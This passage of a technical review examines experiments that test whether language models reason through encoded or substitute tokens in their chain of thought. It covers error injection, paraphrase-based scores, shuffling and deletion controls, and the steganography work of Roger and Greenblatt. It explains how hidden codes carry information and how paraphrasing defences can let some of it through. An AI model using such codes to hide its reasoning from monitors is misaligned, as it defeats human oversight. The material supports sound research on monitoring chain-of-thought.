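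Reinforcement learning in itself does not seem to produce this deference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model specialised for reasoning, followed errors less often than the other two models that Jia and Mu tested, at rates from 2.7% to 16.8% depending on the dataset. These rates cannot replace the missing condition, because none of the models was trained on coin flips and most of the edits changed sentences or numbers rather than a single symbol. But they do show that we cannot assume a high rate of following in the unpenalised model, so the comparison could have had either result.

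The code itself is a reason to be cautious about "underlying method". A model that writes "Heads, Tails, Tails" puts the current state on every line and can always continue from the last one. A model that writes S for an unchanged coin has to look back to an earlier entry for the state, or to the starting side in the prompt if the first entries are all S. Both models keep a running record in the text, so the method may well have survived the penalty in that broad sense, but its details would have changed if the three-letter description is right. With the two-letter code in the paper's figure, each letter could replace its word one for one, which would make the claim easier to believe, though it would still be untested.

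## Corrupting one value and following the error

The coin-flip prefill changed only the first entry of the working, so it could not show whether the later letters mattered. Error injection can test those letters too, because the researcher can change one value anywhere in the model's own working. The model then continues from there, and the researcher checks whether the mistake carries through. Schulz and colleagues did this at every position of nine-step calculations, in eight training runs.

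The researchers specified all the codes and trained models to record each intermediate value of a calculation in an incidental feature of an answer to an unrelated question. They call the sequence of encoded values the trace. The results show how models use a code they have been taught, which may differ from how a model uses one it found for itself under a banned-string penalty.

### An example with a running sum

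One of the calculations was a running sum modulo 3, in which the model adds a list of numbers one at a time and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3. With the inputs 4, 7, 2 and 5, the correct values are 1, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the researcher changes the second value from 2 to 0 and deletes everything after it.

| Input | Correct value | Model that reads its trace | Model that recomputes |
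|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 (kept) | 1 (kept) |
| 7 | 2 | 0 (changed) | 0 (changed) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that reads its trace adds 2 to the false 0 and writes 2, then adds 5 and writes 1. If the model instead recomputes the sum from the inputs, it writes 1 and then 0. The false values stay one ahead of the true ones, modulo 3, because both sums receive the same later inputs. The researcher can therefore classify every later value as following the error, returning to the true sum, or matching neither.

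The last category can reveal guessing, an advantage over the coin task, which has no such outcome. With three possible values, guessing puts about a third of the later values in each category, so a large share that match neither is a sign that the model has lost track.

A model that returns to the correct values after the corrupted one may still have used its trace for some steps. In the example, it needs to recompute only once. After writing the correct third value, 1, it can read from the trace again and add 5 to that value.

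### How the experiment worked

Schulz and colleagues took a trace the model had written, replaced one value with the true value plus one (wrapping round at the top of the range), and used the trace up to that point as a prefill. The model then continued at temperature 1, sampling each token according to the probabilities it assigned. They collected 20 continuations for each of the nine positions, or 180 per run. In another 20 samples per run with no inserted error, between 81% and 100% of the encoded values were correct, depending on the run, so the models could produce the code well enough for the test to be meaningful.

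All eight runs had learned their code. Two were the reinforcement learning runs on the packing problem, with a running sum modulo 2. The other six used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples of the desired output. Three had the modulo-3 sum, and three had a shell game, in which the model tracks a ball hidden under one of five cups as the cups move.

The table gives the percentage of later values in each category, where the paper reports one. The "neither" column is 100% minus the two published figures. The last column is the percentage that would follow the error if the model picked evenly at random among the possible values.

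| Model and task | Followed the error | Returned to the truth | Neither | Followed by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen models, sum modulo 2 | 84% and 71% | No figure | No figure | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sum modulo 3 | 2.5% to 95%, depending on position | No figure | No figure | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, sum modulo 3 | 28% | 43% | 29% | 33% |
| Inkling-Small, sum modulo 3 | 53% | 24% | 23% | 33% |
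| gpt-oss-120B, shell game | 39% | 18% | 43% | 20% |
| Inkling-Small, shell game | 52% | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, shell game | 32% | 31% | 37% | 20% |

These overall figures mostly describe early errors. An error in the first position leaves eight later values to classify, and the number falls by one with each position, reaching zero at the ninth. Of the 36 later values across all nine positions, 26 follow an error in one of the first four.

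### Which models followed the error

The result was clearest in the two runs with the modulo-2 sum, which followed the error in 84% and 71% of later values, wherever the researchers had placed it. A running sum modulo 2 is equivalent to the coin task, with 1 for a change of side and 0 for no change. So at least some models that track a two-state variable in code depend on the later entries as well as the first, although this does not show that the coin model did.

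Qwen3.6-35B-A3B behaved differently on the modulo-3 sum. When the error was in the first position, only 2.5% of the later values followed it. The share rose to 8% for the second position, 19% for the third, 45% for the fourth, and between 80% and 95% for later positions. These figures are rough because each comes from 20 continuations, and the values within a continuation tend to be right or wrong together. But the rise from 2.5% to at least 80% is far too large to be noise, and guessing would have given about 33% at every position.

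This run also shows that an overall figure can be misleading. Qwen followed late errors nearly every time, but its overall share on the modulo-3 sum is between 34% and 38% if every later value counts equally. That share alone would suggest that the model mostly does not use its trace.

The same caution applies to the other two models that learned the modulo-3 sum. Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, followed the error in 53% of later values and returned to the correct value in 24%. Nemotron-3-Super, from NVIDIA, followed it in 28% and returned to the correct value in 43%. Both had the same kind of training on the same task, and Schulz and colleagues conclude that whether a model uses its trace depends on the model as well as the task. Inkling-Small mostly read its trace, while they describe Nemotron-3-Super as mostly recomputing.

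"Mostly" overstates the result for Nemotron-3-Super, whose three shares are not far from the even split that guessing would produce. If the values within a continuation always went right or wrong together, each share would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so the 43% is probably above the guessing level and the 28% can't be distinguished from it. The paper's main text describes the model as losing track and producing values that fit neither trace, while the appendix says that it recomputes. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a model that recovered from many early errors and guessed after later ones would produce figures like these. The paper's chart of each run's results by position is a better guide here than the overall shares.

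### How far models can compute without the trace

Schulz and colleagues explain Qwen's pattern by a limit on latent recomputation. To recover from an error in the first position, the model has to add up two inputs without help from the trace, and by the seventh position it has to add up eight. They put the limit at about three to four steps. Up to that limit the models mostly recompute the value, and beyond it they mostly follow the one in the trace.

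One of the paper's unsuccessful reinforcement learning runs suggests a similar limit. The model encoded the first of its five values perfectly but was near chance from the third value on. Nobody had altered that model's trace, so this evidence is independent of the injection test.

A shortcut could have undermined the explanation. Because the researchers changed only one value, a model could have skipped it, gone back to the correct value just before it and added two inputs. This would be equally easy at any position, so if Qwen had done it, it would have followed late errors as rarely as early ones. It followed most late errors, so it apparently did not use the shortcut.

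The point at which a model switches from recomputing to following depends on both its ability and how much weight it gives to the trace when the trace conflicts with its own calculation. The models in the modulo-2 runs followed errors even in the first position, where recovery requires adding two numbers that are each 0 or 1. One of those runs used the same Qwen model that hardly ever followed first-position errors on the modulo-3 sum. It could probably add two such small numbers, so training may have made it rely on the trace even where it did not need to.

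The limit also varies between models and tasks. Without any written working, GPT-5.5 got 45 of 50 ten-step modulo-2 sums right, although it was no better than chance at 24 steps. Ten steps is well beyond three or four, but GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than those in the injection test, and it was doing only the sums, while they were also writing an answer to another question.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured a comparable limit on a path-finding task. The model is given a central point with several branches of equal length and must name the first step towards a target at the end of one branch. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the path back from the target. It must do this in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers. Small transformers trained from scratch learned to do this for paths of up to three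 steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt. These are the greatest depths at which the models did detectably better than guessing, so reliable performance may stop earlier.

The same work gives a reason not to treat these numbers as fixed. Models trained on five-step paths could solve some eight-step ones, although models trained directly on eight-step paths never rose above chance. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard cases. The limit they found therefore mainly reflects the difficulty of discovering a method when training rewards only the final answer. A step along a path is a different operation from an addition, so the counts are not directly comparable with the three to four steps in the injection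 test. But they suggest that a researcher should measure how many steps a particular model can complete without its trace, and place errors beyond that point.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

A model can compute a running sum in parallel, just as it can compute the final side of the coin. Schulz and colleagues therefore regard a correct trace on such a task as weak evidence that the model reasoned through the code, and they added the shell game for comparison.

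Complexity theory makes the distinction precise by modeling a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each needs the previous one's output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, within limits, and may use gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) informally describes these as problems that extremely parallel computation can solve. A single forward pass of a transformer falls in this class, since the number of layers doesn't grow with the input.

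The class NC¹ includes TC⁰ and allows the depth to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can solve those problems in one pass for inputs of every length.

Merrill and colleagues give a light switch, which works like the coin, as an example of the parallel kind. Their example of the harder kind is a series of swaps among five balls, followed by the question of where ball 5 ends up. The effect of each swap depends on where the earlier swaps put the balls. Order also matters with three objects, but tracking three objects is still in TC⁰, so dependence on order is not enough to make a problem sequential. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, even when the moves are limited to A5, the group of 60 rearrangements that an even number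 of swaps can produce.

The shell game in the injection test uses A5. The cups sit at positions 0 to 4, and the ball starts at 0. There are two moves. A rotation shifts every cup up one place and moves the last cup to the start, and a double swap exchanges the cups at 0 and 1 and those at 3 and 4. For the moves rotate, double swap, rotate, rotate, double swap, the ball's positions are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 2. If a researcher changes the third position from 1 to 2, a model that follows the error will write 3 and then 4, while one that recomputes will write 2 and 2. The false and true positions are one place apart after the fourth move and two apart after the fifth, so the error does not stay constant as it does in a sum. The two positions can never coincide, because no move sends two cups to the same place.

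*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that does not depend on its content, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the best that a fixed-depth circuit could achieve. For sufficiently long A5 inputs, that is no better than guessing. The proof does not assume that a person can read the chain of thought, so it also applies to reasoning written in a private code. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained to write out each intermediate state solved A5 problems at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those states.

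Nine moves are too few for this argument to settle the matter. He and colleagues also trained models to answer without written working, and these stayed accurate up to a length that increased with the number of layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, show how models can do this. The language models they trained to track permutations combined neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, instead of applying the moves one by one. Nine moves need only four rounds of combining, and a large model has many more than four layers.

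Some of the models Li and colleagues studied also worked out early whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. This shortcut doesn't help on A5, where every move amounts to an even number of swaps. Combining moves in groups would still work, though, so the intervention is still necessary because a correct nine-step trace in the shell game does not prove that a model read the trace.

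In the shell game, gpt-oss-120B and Inkling-Small showed little sign of recomputing after the intervention. They returned to the truth in 18% and 20% of later values, about the rate expected from guessing among five cups, and followed the error in 39% and 52%. Nemotron-3-Super returned to the truth in 32% and followed the error in 31%. Its traces were also the least accurate without any interference, at 81%. In all three models, the share of later values that followed the error rose with the error's position, from about 20% when the error was in the first position to between 65% and 80% when it was in the last positions.

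Schulz and colleagues had expected these models to follow an error at every position, but after early errors, many values matched neither trace. The moves may explain this. From position 0, a rotation and a double swap both take the ball to position 1, so the correct first value is always 1 and the second is always 0 or 2. Adding one to the first or second value therefore gives a value that could never appear at that point in a correct trace. If the fine-tuning examples started the ball in the same place as the paper's prompts do, every error in the first two positions gave the models a trace unlike any in their training. That may have made them break down, in which case the low figures for early errors would be weak evidence about whether they normally read their traces. An experimenter could avoid the problem by varying the starting cup.

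The researchers also noticed traces in which a model left out one value and shifted all the later ones. They take this as a sign that the model was working in sequence and lost its place, since this would be an odd mistake for a model copying out separately calculated results. They do not say how often it happened.

### The authors' verdict and the swap test

Schulz and colleagues call their evidence that the successful runs reason through the trace "good, but not conclusive". The evidence is that the shell game is difficult and that no model recovered the true trace from errors beyond the first three or four positions. The difficulty argument applies only to long sequences. The injection test, like any edit to the text, does not establish what the model does in an undisturbed run.

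The published figures also measure the later encoded values, not the final answer. A model could compute each entry from the one before and still reach its answer by another route. The researchers describe a second intervention, a swap test, that would check this directly, but they report no results from it. They would take the text a model wrote for one calculation, cut it off just before the answer, and place it under a different calculation. The model would then write only the answer.

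Suppose the text contains the trace for 4, 7, 2 and 5, which ends in 0, and the new question has inputs 1, 3, 8 and 2. Its correct values are 1, 1, 0 and 2. A model that takes its answer from the trace will output 0, and one that works it out from the question will output 2, while an answer of 1 would fit neither.

Low accuracy on the new question, which is the paper's criterion, doesn't quite show that the trace determines the answer, because a model confused by the mismatch would also score badly. A better test is to count how often the model gives the correct answer to the question the trace came from, using only pairs of questions with different answers. A model that always followed the trace would give that answer every time, while one that guessed would give it about a third of the time on the modulo-3 sum.

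Another advantage of a swap over an injected error is that the transplanted trace is internally consistent. The model generated it, and each value follows correctly from the last, although the inputs don't match the new question. An injected error puts a false step in the middle of the model's working, and the model may react to the contradiction. With a swap, the trace conflicts with the question instead, so a model that uses only its trace would not encounter the conflict.

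The swap test could not replace error injection, however, because the model might copy the last value of the trace and ignore the rest. The models in *The Last Word Often Wins* behaved similarly, mostly adopting whatever answer a completed chain of thought stated. A positive result would connect the end of the trace to the answer, but it would not show how the model produced the earlier values. Error injection tests that part, so a researcher would need both tests to follow the calculation from the first value to the answer.

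## Removing, rewording or replacing the reasoning

To inject an error, a researcher has to know which tokens hold a value and what other value could replace it. Removing, rewording or replacing a whole chain of thought doesn't require this knowledge, so a researcher can try it on a model whose substitute tokens nobody has deciphered. These tests can show that an answer depends on the written reasoning, but because they change everything at once, a researcher couldn't tell from a particular wrong answer which token the model had used.

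Liu and colleagues turned these three interventions into scores. After the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, the researchers record the probability it assigned to that answer. They then change the chain of thought and measure that probability again. The answer does not have to be correct, since the scores measure only whether the model would still give it.

### One formula, three interventions

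Let p be the probability of the answer after the original reasoning and q its probability after the intervention. Necessity and substantivity are both

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

For necessity, q comes from a prompt that tells the model not to reason. For substantivity, the researchers replace the reasoning with the same number of tokens of reasoning about an unrelated task. Paraphrasability reverses the top line:

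(log q − log p) / −(log p + log q),

where q is the probability after another model, GPT-4o-mini, has reworded the reasoning and tried to keep its meaning and length.

All three scores lie between −1 and 1, and zero means the intervention did not change how likely the answer is. If the intervention makes the answer much less likely, necessity and substantivity approach 1 and paraphrasability approaches −1.

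| Type of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Positive | About 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |
| Post-hoc | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The last row assumes that the model ignores its written reasoning completely. Liu and colleagues predict only one of the three scores for this case, necessity. Their wording sometimes conflicts with the formulas. For example, they expect "high paraphrasability scores" from encoded reasoning, although the formula makes those scores negative. They also sometimes call substantivity "substitutability", which suggests that the score runs in the opposite direction.

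Encoded reasoning differs from ordinary reasoning only in the paraphrasability column. Removing or replacing substitute tokens can help show that they are not inert, but in this scheme only rewording the reasoning can identify them as a code.

### Why a small change can produce a large score

Paraphrasability can be nearly the same for a large and a small drop in an answer's probability. If rewording lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the natural logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303, so the score is (−2.303 + 0.105) / (0.105 + 2.303), or −0.91. If the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, the logarithms are −0.010 and −0.105, and the score is −0.83, even though the model would still give that answer nine times in ten.

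This is because the score depends only on the ratio r = log q / log p. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by log p gives (1 − r) / (1 + r). The logarithm of a probability close to 1 is close to zero, so even a slight drop in the probability makes its logarithm several times larger in magnitude.

| Probability before | Probability after | Ratio of logarithms | Paraphrasability |
|---|---|---|---|
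| 0.9 | 0.1 | 21.9 | −0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10.5 | −0.83 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 10.0 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.3 | −0.54 |

A loss of less than one percentage point can thus score worse than a loss of forty points. The same distortion affects necessity and substantivity, which differ only in sign. A strongly negative paraphrasability score shows that the answer became less likely, but not that the model would answer differently. Researchers need the probabilities themselves or the accuracy after rewording to show that.

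The distortion matters most when comparing two models. If a penalty run makes a model more certain of its answers, its scores will become more extreme even if those answers depend no more on the wording of its reasoning than before.

### Models trained to reason in known ways

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues needed models whose type of reasoning they already knew. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculating with dates, and finding the size of the largest island, a connected group of ones in a grid of zeros. A different model, Qwen3-4B, scored 15% to 18% on these tasks without written reasoning and 92.5% to 100% with it.

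The experiment used four versions of the model for each task, each trained on 5,000 examples. The baseline version learned from ordinary reasoning. The encoded version learned from the same reasoning rewritten with a fixed codebook. The internalised version learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task and then give the right answer. The post-hoc version had the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write ordinary reasoning before repeating it.

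The codebooks mix private codes with plain renamings. In the island task, the digits 0, 1 and 2 become "plankton", "minnow" and "salmon", which nobody could guess, but "island" becomes "reef" and "up" becomes "northward", which a reader could probably work out. The prompt contained the codebook and a worked example during both training and testing, so the encoded model could look up each code word. A model that develops a code under a banned-string penalty has to rely on what it learned.

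### What the validation found

The main differences from the baseline were in the predicted direction. Necessity was lower for the post-hoc models, paraphrasability for the encoded models and substantivity for the internalised models. Liu and colleagues measured these gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The largest value on their charts is about 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that the baseline's score on a random question is higher than the altered model's score on another random question about 86% of the time. That is enough to distinguish two models over a hundred questions but not to classify a single chain of thought.

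Some predictions failed. The encoded models should have matched the baseline on substantivity, because unrelated text destroys a code as thoroughly as ordinary reasoning. But on the calendar task the encoded model still scored below the baseline at the end of training, and on the island task it scored slightly above. The paraphrasability signal also weakened later in training, most visibly on the island task. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer training might help with substantivity, and that the models' loss of accuracy might explain some of the deviations.

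The accuracy figures support that second suggestion. The table gives each version's accuracy before fine-tuning and after 62 training steps.

| Task | Baseline | Encoded | Internalised | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary strings | 97% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 92% → 98% | 100% → 99% |
| Calendar | 95% → 91% | 85% → 87% | 90% → 11% | 97% → 98% |
| Largest island | 97% → 99% | 96% → 61% | 92% → 48% | 98% → 100% |

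The internalised calendar model's accuracy fell to 11%, below that of Qwen3-4B with no reasoning. The model had learned to write irrelevant text, but there is little sign that it was computing the answer while doing so. Substantivity cannot detect this failure, because replacing one irrelevant passage with another leaves a wrong answer as likely as before. The score therefore stays near zero, as it would if the model had internalised its reasoning. The binary-string model, which ended at 98%, is a better candidate for internalised reasoning, provided that it wrote only filler and would have done worse with no text.

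The encoded island model lost 35 points, so its code may have become less useful while the paraphrasability signal was fading. In the published example, the grid has two ones side by side, which the codebook encodes as two minnows. The model instead wrote "a salmon and a tuna", the words for 2 and 3, and still gave the correct answer, 2. It may have written the cells' column numbers instead of their values, since the cells are in the second and third columns. The answer did not follow from the values the model had written for those cells.

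The raw scores are also further from the predictions than the comparisons with the baseline suggest. On the binary-string and island tasks, paraphrasability was below zero for every version charted, including the one that reasoned in ordinary language. Strings of digits and descriptions of grids are evidently hard to reword without damage. A negative score is therefore a sign of a code only if ordinary reasoning on the same task scores closer to zero.

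Necessity was surprisingly low. If a model assigned its answer a probability of 0.95 with reasoning and 0.18 without, it would score 0.94, but the charted averages stay below about 0.35 for binary strings, 0.1 for the calendar task and 0.5 for islands. OLMo may not have needed the reasoning for many of its answers, or it may have been less certain of them after reasoning than its accuracy suggests.

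Parts of the test were also easy by design. When the researchers removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, they left the correct answer in the prompt, so the model could copy it. A model that had settled on an answer by itself would have to work it out again. To test substantivity, they gave every version the prompt written for the internalised models, which asks for irrelevant reasoning. Taken literally, this removes the given answer from the post-hoc model's prompt and the codebook from the encoded model's. A fall in probability could then come from the new prompt rather than the new reasoning.

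### Paraphrasing as a defence and as a test

Paraphrasing was used earlier to destroy hidden codes. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, first showed that a model could use such a code. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. The user's biography included their birth year and whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To infer the user's politics, the model had to add the age to the birth year and recall who won that election. Models could do this when trained to write out the steps, but not when trained to answer directly.

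The researchers then replaced the steps with a code. They assigned a different opening sentence to each of the 18 elections from 1952 to 2020 and trained the model to begin its reply with the sentence for the right election. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for the 1972 election. On average, the coded openings improved the model's answers significantly, although the model failed to learn the code properly in two of the six training runs.

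A control model, trained to begin with one of the same 18 sentences chosen at random, did no better than a model that answered directly. The improvement therefore came from the choice of sentence rather than the extra tokens. This is stronger evidence about a code than removing the text can provide, because the control keeps the text's length and style and removes only the match between sentence and election. However, it compares separately trained models. Switching the opening sentence in the model that had learned the code would have tested directly whether its answers depended on that sentence.

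To measure how well paraphrasing removes codes, Roger and Greenblatt had an encoder hide a random message in an answer, a second model reword the answer, and a decoder try to recover the message. If the message has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly with frequency f, they estimate the surviving information as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The formula counts a 30-bit message recovered a tenth of the time as about 2.5 bits. It treats every imperfect recovery as a total loss, so it underestimates how much information gets through. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best encoding schemes to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 words).

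The 3-bit limit restricts the rate at which information gets through but does not reduce the information to zero. Choosing one of 18 opening sentences takes about 4.2 bits, and each R or L in the coin task carries one bit. A paraphraser at the limit would therefore destroy most of a closely packed list of coin states, but a code that needed only one or two bits in a long passage might survive.

Roger and Greenblatt specify that the paraphraser must be too weak to read the code, since a stronger one might recognise the hidden information and preserve it. They therefore mostly used GPT-4 to hide messages and GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword them. The same requirement applies when paraphrasing is used as a test. If GPT-4o-mini takes "minnow" for an ordinary noun and keeps it, the digit survives and the code goes undetected. In a follow-up check, Liu and colleagues found average paraphrasability scores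 between −0.020 and −0.048 for encoded reasoning, depending on the paraphraser and its settings. The largest corresponds to a fall in probability from 0.90 to about 0.89, so rewording hardly affected the answers.

A paraphraser that is not given the question can also make the opposite mistake and break a renaming that any person could follow. A reader who has seen the question will recognise "tumpsus" as a misspelling of "tumpus", but the paraphraser might replace it with "creature" and lose the link to the rule about tumpuses. The score would then fall just as if the word had been a private code. Showing the paraphraser the question, as Roger and Greenblatt did in one version of their defence, should prevent some of these errors.

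A researcher who suspects that particular tokens carry information could also make two paraphrases of the reasoning, one that rewords everything except those tokens and one that rewords only them. If only the second lowers accuracy, the drop comes from rewording the suspected tokens. Neither paraphrase tests whether a person could have understood them.

### What the answer loses when the reasoning is gone

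Removing the reasoning takes away both information and time to compute, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model relied on the written reasoning or reasoned internally. Accuracy may also fall simply because a completed chain of thought usually ends by stating the answer, which is removed with it.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested six models on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Removing the reasoning lowered all six models' scores. But for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only the final line gave scores within 2.0 percentage points of those with the full reasoning on both sets, while removing only that line lowered scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. At the moment of answering, these two models mostly needed the conclusion. They may have needed the earlier lines to reach it, but a test on finished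 reasoning cannot show whether they did.

The same problem arises in a study of substitute tokens. The last letter in the coin model's list already encodes the answer, so deleting the whole list would hurt the model's performance even if it used only that letter.

He and colleagues compared four ways of erasing reasoning, one of which replaced it with filler of the same length and so kept the extra positions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. The four methods gave results within 11 points of one another, so the extra positions accounted for little of the reasoning's benefit.

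That conclusion applies to models that were not trained to use filler. A model trained under a penalty might have learned to compute at positions that hold its own substitutes, and dots would not necessarily trigger the same computation. The safest replacement for the model's Rs and Ls is a random sequence of the same two letters, which looks like its usual reasoning but carries no information about the problem, like the random opening sentences in Roger and Greenblatt's control.

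He et al. also erased reasoning on a task that requires tracking rearrangements of five objects, where theory predicts that filler cannot help on long inputs. Small transformers trained with reinforcement learning solved 71% to 80% of 32-step problems with their reasoning. Without its content they solved 1.4% to 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing among the 60 possible arrangements. This result alone does not rule out internalised reasoning, because four-layer networks trained to answer without written working could track about 30 steps in one pass. The evidence is stronger at 128 steps, where models trained to write out each state still solved every problem with their reasoning but fell to chance without its content. Four layers appear to be too few to track a sequence of that length with any filler.

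### Shuffling

Shuffling keeps every token and changes only the order. In He and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500 and AIME, shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing all the reasoning, to zero on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts.

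The sentences were shuffled after the model had finished reasoning, and one of them still stated the answer, so the result does not show that their order was unimportant to the reasoning. When the same study cut the reasoning short, accuracy rose with the chance that the remaining part already contained the answer. Given the first quarter, half and three-quarters of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the 2024 AIME problems. The answer already appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of those partial texts.

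For the coin code, the effect of a shuffle would depend on what the researcher moved. The model numbers its entries, so shuffling whole lines would still show which letter belongs to the last flip. Shuffling only the letters would put the wrong state on many lines. To test whether the earlier letters matter, a researcher would have to keep the last letter fixed and let the model continue from the altered list, since a model that answers immediately may read only the end.

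Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, shuffled a code that has no ordinary meaning. They added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary without assigning them meanings, and trained the model to write up to 128 of them before its response. The code arose without a banned-string penalty. In the first training stage, the model's answer could draw on an ordinary written solution only through the hidden values at the new tokens' positions. Later stages removed the written solution, and reinforcement learning then rewarded sequences that led to good responses.

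The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. For ordinary reasoning, the researchers reordered larger blocks of text instead of single tokens.

| Type of reasoning | Original order | Reordered | First 32 tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokens, before reinforcement learning | 87.4% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| New tokens, after reinforcement learning | 90.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary text, before reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
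| Ordinary text, after reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 81.6% | 80.8% |

Each accuracy comes from 500 problems, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about two points if the samples are independent. The 7.8-point loss after reinforcement learning is therefore clear, but the 4.2-point loss before it is borderline. Ramji and colleagues call the losses compelling evidence that the model had learned to combine the tokens in a meaningful order.

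The order of the new tokens evidently affects the answer, but shuffling them may also have lowered scores by disrupting the model with unfamiliar sequences. A version of the model trained to answer with no chain of thought scored 85.8%, higher than either model with reordered new tokens. If shuffling had only removed information, those two models should have scored close to 85.8%. The comparison is between separately trained models, though, and the gaps are small.

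The shuffle also cannot separate the identity of the tokens from what the model computes at their positions. Each token's hidden values depend on the tokens before it, so reordering them changes both. A model given identical pause tokens scored 78.6%, compared with 90.8% for the new tokens in the paper's main comparison. But the pause-token model had not gone through the same training, which may account for much of the gap. One could test the tokens themselves by taking the sequence the model wrote for one problem and placing it before another, as in the swap test.

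### Deleting selected passages

A researcher might delete only the passages that look like nonsense, rather than all of the reasoning, and see whether the model still gets the answer. This experiment could have tested the judgement in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* that the stray fragments were not needed.

*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) describes a similar experiment on ordinary reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a filter marked the steps it classed as noise. The researchers deleted those steps, which shortened the reasoning by about 70%, and had the model produce a new answer from the rest. Accuracy was 80.00%, compared with 81.43% with the full text.

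The filter evidently kept what the model needed to state its answer, but the deleted steps may still have contributed to it. A deleted step may have produced a value that the model used in a later step, and once the later step is written, the model no longer needs the earlier one. To find out whether a passage mattered when the model wrote it, researchers have to let the model continue from that point, as in error injection.

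This matters especially for a running code. Deleting every letter except the last from the coin model's list would probably leave its answer unchanged, even if the model had worked out each letter from the one before. A filter based on ordinary meaning might also classify the letters as noise. If removing them lowered accuracy, the researcher would know that they had contributed something, but would still have to replace them with filler to see whether they supplied information or room to compute.

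## Other explanations for a result, and the controls that rule them out

A model can score higher when it writes in a code even if it doesn't use the code to reason. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 keep track of a changing orientation while it answered an unrelated request. They prompted it to record each state using either the first letter of a sentence or word counts. It named the final orientation correctly 75.6% of the time with the first-letter code, 75.5% with the word-count code, and 72.1% when they didn't ask for a code. They took the difference as a sign that the model was reasoning in the code.

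Each figure comes from 1,200 samples. If the samples are independent, a 3.5-point gap is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be dismissed. Schulz and colleagues found a more specific problem in the prompts when they tried to replicate the result in 2026.

### A gain that came from the instructions

A model might do better with the encoding prompts simply because they explained the task more fully. The word-count instructions stated which running counts went with which state, and the first-letter instructions listed the possible states and worked through a change from one to another. The prompt without a code contained neither explanation.

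OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Schulz and colleagues tested seven models of similar general capability from the same period. In their version, the direction is north or south and each move keeps or reverses it, which makes the task equivalent to coin tracking. They added a matched prompt that restated the task as the encoding instructions did but didn't ask for a code. If a model reasons through a code, it should do better with the encoding instructions than with either the matched prompt or the original one.

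| Model | Original prompt | Matched prompt | First-letter code | Word-count code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 61.2% | 67.6% | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.9% | 54.5% | 45.9% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.0% | 65.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 61.3% | 65.1% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 49.4% | 53.5% | 57.9% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3 | 60.9% | 55.5% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
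| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.5% | 60.8% | 50.9% | 55.3% |

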